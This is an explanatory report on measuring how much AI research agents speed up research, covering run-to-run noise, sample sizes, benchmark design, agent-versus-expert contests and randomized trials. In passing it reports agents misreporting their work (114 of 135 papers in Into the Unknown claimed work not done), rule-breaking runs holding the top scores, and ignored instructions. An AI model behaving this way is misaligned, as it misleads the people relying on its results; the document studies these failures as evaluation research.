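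In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common failures such as deception and sycophancy. Claude's best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large as the original, and held up in a separate audit that tested behaviour over several turns of conversation. The original models were small, so moving to the larger one was a much easier step than moving to Claude Sonnet 4.

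## Noise and results that cannot be repeated

An AI research agent can beat a strong, well-tuned baseline on a sound test and still lose when someone repeats the comparison. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, ran into this problem years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, averaged each group, and found a statistically significant difference between them (p = 0.0016). A researcher comparing two algorithms this way could therefore mistake the effect of random seeds for an improvement.

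### Where the variation comes from

Training seeds affect every method that trains a neural network, and in architecture search, changing the seed alone changed how many of the networks ranked. Research agents add a larger source of variation, because a language model picks its words partly at random and an early choice can affect everything that follows.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran six agents ten times each at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random the word choices are). An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems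 on average, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. A temperature of zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely word, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change which word is picked when two are almost equally likely.

Repeating only the last step of an agent's work can miss most of the noise in its results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. When they retrained an agent's finished program from scratch, its score changed by no more than about 0.0002. When they reran the agent itself, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The gap would be smaller for neural networks,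 because training them is noisier than training the decision trees used here.

The choice of task can change which algorithm scores higher. Henderson and colleagues found that an algorithm called DDPG outscored another, TRPO, on the running robot, with an average of 5,037 against 1,255, but scored lower on a hopping robot, with 1,632 against 2,965. Software can also affect scores. Three published versions of TRPO, run with the same settings on the running robot, scored 1,939, 834 and 205. Using a different processor can change any result that depends on running time, as Anthropic found when it repeated its training-code test.

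A company that hosts a model can change it without telling users. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names and agent versions, but the hosting services chose which build of each model answered, and nobody recorded which. When they compared a larger model with a smaller one, they ran the two a day apart, so a change on the server could have added to the difference or hidden part of it. Running both models over the same period, in random order, guards against this.

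### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a comparison has two arms, such as work with and without AI, with n runs in each. If scores within each arm have standard deviation s, the measured difference between the arms' mean scores has a standard error of s√(2/n).

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists, so they require a measured difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. They also usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For that, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting d = 2.8 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

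n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues' figures fit this rule. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Each run covers all 500 problems.

The formula needs a difference, but a task speedup is a ratio. Logarithms convert one to the other, since the log of a ratio of two times is the difference between their logs. Suppose the natural logs of completion times have a standard deviation of 0.7, so that about two-thirds of tasks take between half and twice the typical time.

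| True speedup | Difference in log time (d) | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 236 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 48 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 4 |

The last row is slightly optimistic, since so few runs also give a poor estimate of s. About six would be safer.

With three runs per arm, an experiment would detect a true speedup of 1.5 only about 11% of the time. The measured speedup would have to exceed 3 to be statistically significant, so when the experiment did detect the speedup, the estimate would be more than twice the true value. Three runs are enough only when the difference between the arms is at least about three times the standard deviation.

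*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applied this kind of calculation to reinforcement learning and noted that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Halving s cuts the required number of runs to a quarter, so experimenters can also reduce s, for example by comparing the arms on the same tasks or adjusting for how long each task was expected to take.

### Checklists and lookup tables

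Architecture search researchers responded to the field's failures with stricter reporting and ways to repeat experiments with less computation. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) contains a checklist of 14 practices. Lindauer and Hutter recommend that researchers release the code for both the search and the final training, even if it is untidy, because they may never find time to clean it up. Researchers should compare methods on the same data, search space and training code, include random sampling and random search in the comparison, and report the hardware and software versions. If a search method needs tuning on a new dataset, they should include the tuning time in the method's total running time. They should also run each method with several seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. Lindauer and Hutter sometimes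 had to run a published program several times to match its reported result, which suggests that the original researchers had been lucky.

Few groups have the computing power for so many repeats. For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) therefore trained every design in a small search space of about 423,000 networks in advance. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four training lengths. The five million training runs took more than 100 years of processor time on Google's TPU chips. Anyone testing a search method can look up a design's accuracy instead of training it. Each lookup returns one of the three results at random, which preserves some of the noise.

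The table let Ying and colleagues run each of several search methods 500 times, which would otherwise have taken more than 900 years of processor time. For every method, luck made the gap between the network it found and the best one in the table vary about tenfold from run to run. Even so, the three best methods reached random search's final accuracy about five times as fast as random search did, a much firmer result than most earlier claims in the field.

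But the table covered one dataset, one set of training settings and a small search space. Its best network reached 94.3% accuracy, well below the records of the time. It also couldn't speed up weight-sharing methods such as ENAS and DARTS, whose results were among the most disputed. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) added more datasets and worked with nearly all methods, but its search space had only 15,625 designs.

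Lookup tables also gave researchers a reason to keep using the same data. Lindauer and Hutter had already warned that more than 300 papers relied mainly on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank. *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (2024) points out that the tables made results quick to produce on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on other datasets. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) compared methods across 25 combinations of search space and dataset, and found that success on the two best-known tables did not guarantee success elsewhere. In *NAS-Bench-360* (2021), network rankings agreed closely across sets of images but were uncorrelated across more varied tasks. Researchers were still uncertain how methods would perform on other tasks, even though they had nearly eliminated the uncertainty from repeat runs on a few.

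### More runs or more tasks

An uplift figure usually describes a kind of work, such as machine-learning engineering, and the tasks in an experiment are a sample of it. Let a be the standard deviation of the true log speedup across tasks, and b the standard deviation between repeats of the comparison on one task. With T tasks and R repeats of each, the average log speedup has a standard error of

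√(a²/T + b²/(T × R))

Extra repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose that a and b are both 0.6 and the measured speedup is 2.

| Tasks | Repeats per task | Total comparisons | 95% interval for the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 1.5 to 2.7 |

Thirty comparisons on thirty tasks give a more precise answer than a thousand comparisons on ten tasks. Repeating a task is still useful for estimating b and for showing how reliable an agent is on it. Repeats matter more than extra tasks if the task itself is the goal, as when a company wants one particular program to run faster.

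Repeating runs on the same test data cannot show whether a gain carries over to other data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times on their flight task and scored the resulting programs on flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, the programs' gain over the starting code was only a third as large.

### Probability of improvement

An average can hide how often one method beats another. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend also reporting the probability of improvement, which is the chance that method X outscores method Y on a randomly chosen task:

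P(X > Y) = (1/M) × Σ P(X_m > Y_m)

M is the number of tasks, and X_m and Y_m are the scores of one run of each method on task m. Researchers estimate the probability that X beats Y on a task by comparing every run of X with every run of Y and calculating the share that X wins. If X's three runs scored 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 and Y's scored 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, X wins six of the nine comparisons, or 67%.

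Agarwal and colleagues calculated the probability of improvement for published claims on Procgen, a set of 16 video games. It was only 50% to 70% for several claims, and 40% to 50% for one.

The probability of improvement can be low even when the average difference is clear. Over 52 runs per pairing, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the larger model beat the smaller one by an average of 0.0091, about seven standard errors. When they compared one run of each, the smaller model still won 28% of the time.

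The measure also doesn't reflect the size of a gain, so it can't replace an uplift figure. An AI system that saves 1% of the time on every task could have a probability of improvement of 100%. Another that halves the time on 30% of tasks and adds a minute to each of the rest would have a probability of 30%, but could save far more time overall.

### A study with 756 runs

Many evaluations in 2026 still use one to three runs per task. The guidance for MLE-Bench, the set of Kaggle competitions, is to use at least three. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest studies of research agents so far, ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, for a total of 756 runs. The tasks included training models, speeding up software and writing code for graphics processors. Each came with working but deliberately weak code, an expert's solution, and a time limit of 2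 to 12 hours. An automatic checker scored the final result from 0 to 1 relative to the starting code and the expert's solution. All the models used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The last column below is a rough estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so dividing the gap between the two scores by 0.85 gives the estimate.

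| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three runs | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.17 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 0.20 |

The strongest and weakest models are 0.237 apart on average score but only 0.122 apart on the best of three runs. Li and colleagues conclude that reliability separates the models more than peak performance does. The weaker models' scores did vary more between runs, and taking the best of three helps a variable model most. The best score is the relevant one when the user can tell which run was best. An automatic checker makes that easy, though the user still has to do all three runs. In open-ended research without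 a checker, the average is closer to what a researcher would get.

The gap between Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too large to be noise on these tasks. The order of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is unclear, because their averages differ by only 0.019, with a standard error of about 0.015 from run-to-run variation alone, and GPT-5.5 is ahead on best scores. Kimi K2.7 Code's average rose by 0.055 when it used its own developer's coding tool instead of Claude Code, which is nearly three times the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Only four tasks involved GPU code, too few to say much about GPU programming in general. The runs date from June and July 2026, and newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

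Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did enough runs to estimate how often a small comparison picks the wrong winner. When they drew three runs from each of two pairings, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken about 39 to 113 runs per arm. Three runs were still useful for getting a better program, because keeping the best one raised the typical score by 0.0081. This works only if someone first removes the runs that broke the rules, because the 10 rule-breaking runs out of 312 included the seven highest scores.

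#### Noise inside the agent's own research

Noise can also mislead an agent while it works. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to choose training data that would make a small model better at following instructions. An early attempt scored 0.52 on 50 questions, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. The standard error with so few questions was 0.07, so the gain could easily have been chance, but the agent spent about eight rounds pursuing it. A test on all 541 questions then showed that every substantial round of training had made the model worse. Better testing at the start would have left time for other ideas, so a single score from this run is weak evidence of what the agent could have done.

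*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an agent that develops control software for spacecraft, with built-in checks against such mistakes. The system measures how much scores vary between seeds, retrains the best design with new seeds, and removes the agent's changes one at a time to see which matter. On two problems, docking and approaching another spacecraft, the agent's results exceeded the seed noise by many standard deviations. These checks show that a particular discovery is real, but measuring how often the agent makes such discoveries would require rerunning the whole search.

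### When outsiders cannot rerun the experiment

Li and Talwalkar's 2019 audit found that missing code and random seeds kept others from exactly reproducing architecture searches. Anyone with the code, the seeds and enough processors could have tried. An experiment with an AI research agent may depend on a particular hosted model, and if the company retires or alters that model, nobody outside can repeat the experiment. Outsiders also cannot repeat the measurements behind some of the most important uplift figures, because these concern models that companies use internally before release, or work on private code and data.

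Models with downloadable weights avoid part of the problem if researchers keep a copy and run it themselves. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used only such models, but they accessed them through hosting services and so couldn't record the exact builds.

Cost also limits how many runs researchers can do. An average run with Opus 4.7 in Li and colleagues' study cost about $90. By the formula, detecting a difference of 0.02 on a single task with a standard deviation of 0.06 would take 144 runs per arm, or about $13,000 per arm at that price. The test of whether AIDE² could speed up its own improvement stopped at three runs per arm because of cost, and it was inconclusive.

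For an uplift figure to be reliable, new runs on a comparable model and similar tasks need to lead to the same conclusion, but they don't need to reproduce the original results exactly. Agarwal and colleagues note that fixing the random seeds doesn't show whether a method would do well with other seeds.

Detailed records can answer some of the questions that a rerun would. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published their data, their code and every program the agents delivered. Others can check those programs for broken rules, score them on new data and recalculate the variation between runs without paying for new agent runs. Li and colleagues had each agent save every version of its code and keep a journal, which exposed the wasted rounds in the training-data task. A company could release similar records after removing its secrets. But records can't reveal runs that the company left out or show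 how often a new run would succeed.

To check whether a result can be repeated, someone with access has to run the agent again. An outside evaluator working inside the company could choose a random sample of tasks after the company has submitted its results, and repeat them on the original model. If errors or cheating had produced one result in five, a sample of ten tasks would include at least one bad result 89% of the time. The company would have to keep the original model and its tools available until the evaluator had finished.

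## Human experts as the comparison

Evaluators have to compare an agent with researchers to find out whether it can do their work. People are harder to hold constant than programs because they learn the task as they go, and their results depend on their pay and tools. The results of the 2026 contests also seem to contradict one another. Agents beat experts at designing experiments and finding training methods, but experts rejected the papers that agents wrote by themselves.

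### Setting the terms

The time limit alone can determine whether an AI agent or a human expert scores higher. Suppose the agent scores 50 points in its first hour and gains 2 more in each further hour, while the expert spends two hours reading the code and then gains 10 points an hour. The agent leads by 64 to 60 after eight hours, but the expert leads by 70 to 66 after nine.

A time limit can also hide how long the slower side takes. In CORE-Bench, people or agents reproduce published results from a paper's code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a fifth of the people working alone ran out of time at three hours, while everyone working with an agent finished. Counting the unfinished sessions as three hours underestimates how long people take alone, and so underestimates the speedup from AI.

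Evaluators also have to decide what to hold equal when they compare an agent with a human expert. An agent can work through the night, so over three calendar days it gets far more working time than a person. The winner can depend on whether the two are given equal working hours, equal processor time or equal money.

The AI and the human expert need the same chips and data, and the expert needs time to learn the setup. Otherwise the comparison partly measures how quickly a newcomer can start, which understates what a researcher can do on a familiar project. Pay matters because someone on a flat fee has little reason to work for the last few points. The number of attempts matters too, since the best of several people will normally beat the average person.

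Whether the human expert may use AI depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Comparing an agent with an unaided expert shows whether it can replace a researcher of a few years ago. To learn whether it can replace a researcher today, the evaluator has to let the expert use her usual tools. Neither comparison directly measures how much the agent speeds up research. An agent that loses to an expert may still double her speed when she works with it, and one that beats her may save her little time if the task takes up only an hour of her week.

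### RE-Bench and the 32-hour result

METR's RE-Bench (2024) shows how much the time limit affects the comparison between human experts and AI agents. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems, each with a program that scores the result, and 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

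The 32 hours are a total over several separate attempts by different people, with only the best attempt counted. Part of the experts' lead therefore came from this selection, and the result is weaker evidence than it seems about how a single researcher improves over a long project.

The agents in that contest used models from 2024, so the result is now out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still used RE-Bench as a warning test. Gemini 3 Pro beat the company's earlier models, especially on two of the seven tasks, but its total score was well below the company's alert threshold. That threshold marks a level of risk, not human expert performance, so the report doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have beaten the experts.

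Newer engineering tests suggest that the best agents have caught up with people. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat human-built solutions on all six tasks and scored 1.25 overall. The other ten agents averaged 0.60, and six of the 11 scored zero on one of the tasks. The human solutions were finished systems, not timed attempts, so this test can't show whether people would still pull ahead with more time.

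### TasteVal

A contest like RE-Bench tests two skills at once, writing the code and deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them to measure part of what researchers call taste: designing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results.

The comparison uses eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The details are secret so that future models can't learn the answers. The contestant, a person or a model, describes experiments but writes no code. A separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 codes each experiment and runs it on a single H100 graphics processor. The agent isn't told whether the contestant is a person or a model. An attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours in total. The contestant sees scores on one set of data during the attempt, but the final score comes from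 a hidden set.

The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although an AI did all their programming. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted, while each model received its average score over six attempts. This difference in scoring put the models at a disadvantage.

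Experts still had to get used to the setup. In their best attempts, an automatic monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposed experiments, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected proposals left out necessary details. Across all the human attempts, the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of processor time and the last ten. Rejected proposals used no processor time, so the rejections probably hurt the experts little on the main measure.

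| Contestant | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
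| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.93) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in this table whose whole interval lies above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes its result. The intervals are wide because a model's lead or deficit often varies greatly between tasks.

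#### What the factor of 2.3 measures

The compute multiplier compares the processor time that each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Here s is the lower of the two final scores. The side with the lower score is treated as having taken its full 40 hours, and the other side as having taken only the hours it needed to reach s. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 1/4 on another average to 1.

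Counting the whole budget magnifies small differences. Suppose that both sides reach the same score after 25 hours and then stall, until one makes a trivial improvement in the last hour of a 40-hour budget. The model's multiplier is 40/25, or 1.6, if the model makes the improvement, and 25/40, or about 0.6, if the expert does. This can favour either side, so it adds noise more than bias.

The direct comparison also stops working for models far from the human level, because a model gets no credit for exceeding the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5 and convert the result using an estimate of how Opus 5 compares with the experts, so the 2.3 figure also depends on this second estimate.

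Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, but its final scores were only 14% higher than the best experts'. The multiplier doesn't account for thinking time or money. The median model attempt took 48 hours from start to finish, while the median expert worked for 67 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including wages.

The test also leaves out other parts of research. The tasks came ready-made, so nobody had to choose a problem worth solving. Experiments ran one at a time on one chip, whereas AI companies run many at once on far more chips. And because the experts had an AI programmer, the 2.3 figure compares two ways of directing the same programmer and doesn't measure uplift over research without AI.

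The attempts differed in some ways that the multiplier doesn't show. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. Neither side was more original, at least as judged by the language model that classified the submissions. It found no newly invented component in 540 submissions by models or in any by the experts.

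#### Doubling every three months

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released since 2023. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no such change of pace.

Both trends can hold because progress on a task slows down over the 40 hours. Late in an attempt, a small gain in score takes many hours of experiments, so a model that finds slightly better experiments saves a lot of processor time. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose from 1.01 to 1.14, while the multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30. Efficiency has recently doubled roughly every three months, but the final score has not.

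The choice of 40 hours matters less here than the time limit did in RE-Bench. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated their results as if the attempts had ended earlier. With any limit of 10 hours or more, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. Even with a five-hour limit, the models ranked in nearly the same order, though shorter limits gave longer doubling times.

As an exercise, they also put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at designing experiments, and that a trend measured on one chip holds for the huge experiments that companies run.

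### One idea against 150 attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compares how well AI agents and people invent methods for training small open models out of bad behaviours, such as deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each of ten such behaviours, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

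A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so failing to improve the model on just one benchmark makes the overall score zero. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. They could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

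Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers and the agents worked under different conditions. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise anything, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. The researchers proposed about four ideas for each failure. If human and agent ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four only 1.0, so the agents would win easily without having better ideas.

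For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result could have tried a gentler version of the training. The best human proposal for reducing deception even listed its settings as "starting values to tune". Like the agents' winning method, it trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it, and the two differed mainly in their refinements.

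In a second, fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas and 30 from the agents' own, with the same chance to test and revise. Both groups did about equally well, with no measurable advantage from the human ideas. However, all the agents had read the same survey of earlier research and could drop a human idea that wasn't working.

The agents still have a real advantage. They can try 150 methods at about $4 an hour, which a researcher paid $150 an hour can't do, and an uplift figure should count that. The study supports the claim that agents can search cheaply for training methods when a benchmark scores them, but it is weak evidence that the agents' ideas are better than a researcher's.

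### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues call their test of agents on two unpublished papers a "shadow evaluation", because the agent works on the same question as the original authors without seeing their answer. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, but the engineering went better than predicted. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

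The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, despite explicit instructions.

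This test compared the agents' work with the standard of a good conference paper. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more processor time, and no researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days. The rejections therefore show that the agents fell short of that standard, but not how far an expert would have got in the same time.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, isolated the ability to tell a promising project from a poor one, one of the skills the agents seemed to lack. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time on 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would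 be right 77% of the time.

The 77% figure has limited reliability. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed that proposal with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The test also includes only pairs where the first researcher was strongly confident and gave the proposals scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, so on typical pairs there was hardly any expert consensus for a model to match.

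Some of the models' errors came from misjudging what the researchers valued. When two proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

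TASTE is also limited because its correct answers are the researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the projects, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. TasteVal ran the experiments and used a hidden test set to determine who had chosen well.

### How the choice of cases changes the winner

Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers at choosing the next step in an investigation, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments from real work sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. A model saw the session up to that point and proposed what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November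 2025.

Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move. There the models won only about 20% of the time. If detours make up a share p of all the moments in a researcher's work, the overall rate of wins would be roughly

W = 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

With detours at one moment in ten, the model would win about 24% of the time. It would need detours at more than two-thirds of all moments to win more often than it lost.

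Even this overall rate could mislead, because which moments went into each set depended on their outcomes. If you pick out a chess player's blunders, almost any other player's suggestion will be better, even an equally good player's. At the strong moments the bias favors the researcher, because the judge knows that the researcher's move worked but has to imagine how the model's would have gone. A fair test would pick moments at random before anyone knows the outcome and show the same moments to a second researcher.

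Anthropic acknowledges that the 64% isn't a like-for-like comparison with people and presents it as a way to track models over time. It works better for that because every model was tested on the same 129 moments.

### Why the results disagree

The age of the models can't explain the disagreement, because three of the studies used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. It came close to the best experts in TasteVal, beat the researchers' ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues, and wrote the two rejected papers. Newer models have not clearly done better at open-ended work either. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE.

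*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 follow-up projects proposed by scientists in fields such as plasma physics and chemistry. The agents had no time limit and knew in advance the conditions a paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met them all, and 114 failed an honesty check, for example by claiming work that had not been done or contradicting their own records. Among the newer models, GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty checks on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. As with the shadow evaluations, no scientist attempted the projects on the same terms.

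Elicitation changes scores enough to reverse a close comparison. In TasteVal, Opus 5 scored 0.58 against the experts at low effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking while experiments ran, it reached 2.11. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum. The agents in the shadow evaluations may also have been capable of better work, since they left much of their budget unspent. But in the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used its whole budget in just over two days and still made most of the same mistakes. Better elicitation would probably improve the agents' papers, though nobody has shown that it would get one accepted.

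Harsh human graders don't account for much of the gap. The authors who rejected the agents' papers may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own favoured answers to the questions. Conference reviewing is erratic even without such biases. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The agents' two papers were not borderline cases, however. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended either one for acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the authors. Lee and colleagues replaced overall impressions with detailed checklists and an AI judge, and still no paper passed.

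The remaining explanation, the type of task, fits the pattern best. Agents did well when a program could score each attempt within minutes or hours, and badly when they had to decide what would count as progress. The evidence is mostly indirect because the studies differ in many other ways. Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to testing this directly. They repeated four of their tasks without telling the models how the scoring worked or showing them any scores, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion.

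With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also never tried the harder versions, and their scores might have dropped as much as the models' did. Running the same four tasks again with experts who can't see the scores would show whether people have an advantage on them.

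## Randomized trials and surveys of people using AI

Randomized trials and surveys measure how much faster people work with AI's help, which contests between agents and experts don't measure. Surveys are easier to run than trials because they only require asking people how much AI helps, but people's own estimates were badly wrong when METR checked them against measured times.

### Estimating a speedup from random assignment

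METR has run two trials that randomized, for each task, whether software developers could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the first trial. Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then labeled each task "AI allowed" or "AI not allowed". The developers did the tasks and reported their working time.

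Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. The coin toss makes the two groups of tasks equally hard on average. Listing the tasks beforehand helps avoid a problem with some other field studies, which counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a program). AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one change into several.

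The trial estimates the effect of AI with a regression on the logarithm of time:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and ε is the variation that the model leaves unexplained. β converts to a percentage change in time and to a task speedup:

change in time = exp(β) − 1

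task speedup = exp(−β)

The published result of the first trial implies that β was about 0.174. Since exp(0.174) is 1.19, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, and the task speedup was 1/1.19, or 0.84. The standard error of β was about 0.079, so its 95% interval is 0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.079, or 0.019 to 0.329. Exponentiating both ends gives an increase in task time of 2% to 39%.

The coin toss alone prevents bias in the long run, but the forecasts make the estimate more precise. They correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they explain roughly a third of the variation. They also correct for chance differences between the two groups of tasks. In the first trial, the average AI-allowed task took 34% longer than the average task without AI. But the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. They were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with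 106 for the others. Adjusting for the forecasts helped bring the estimate down to 19%.

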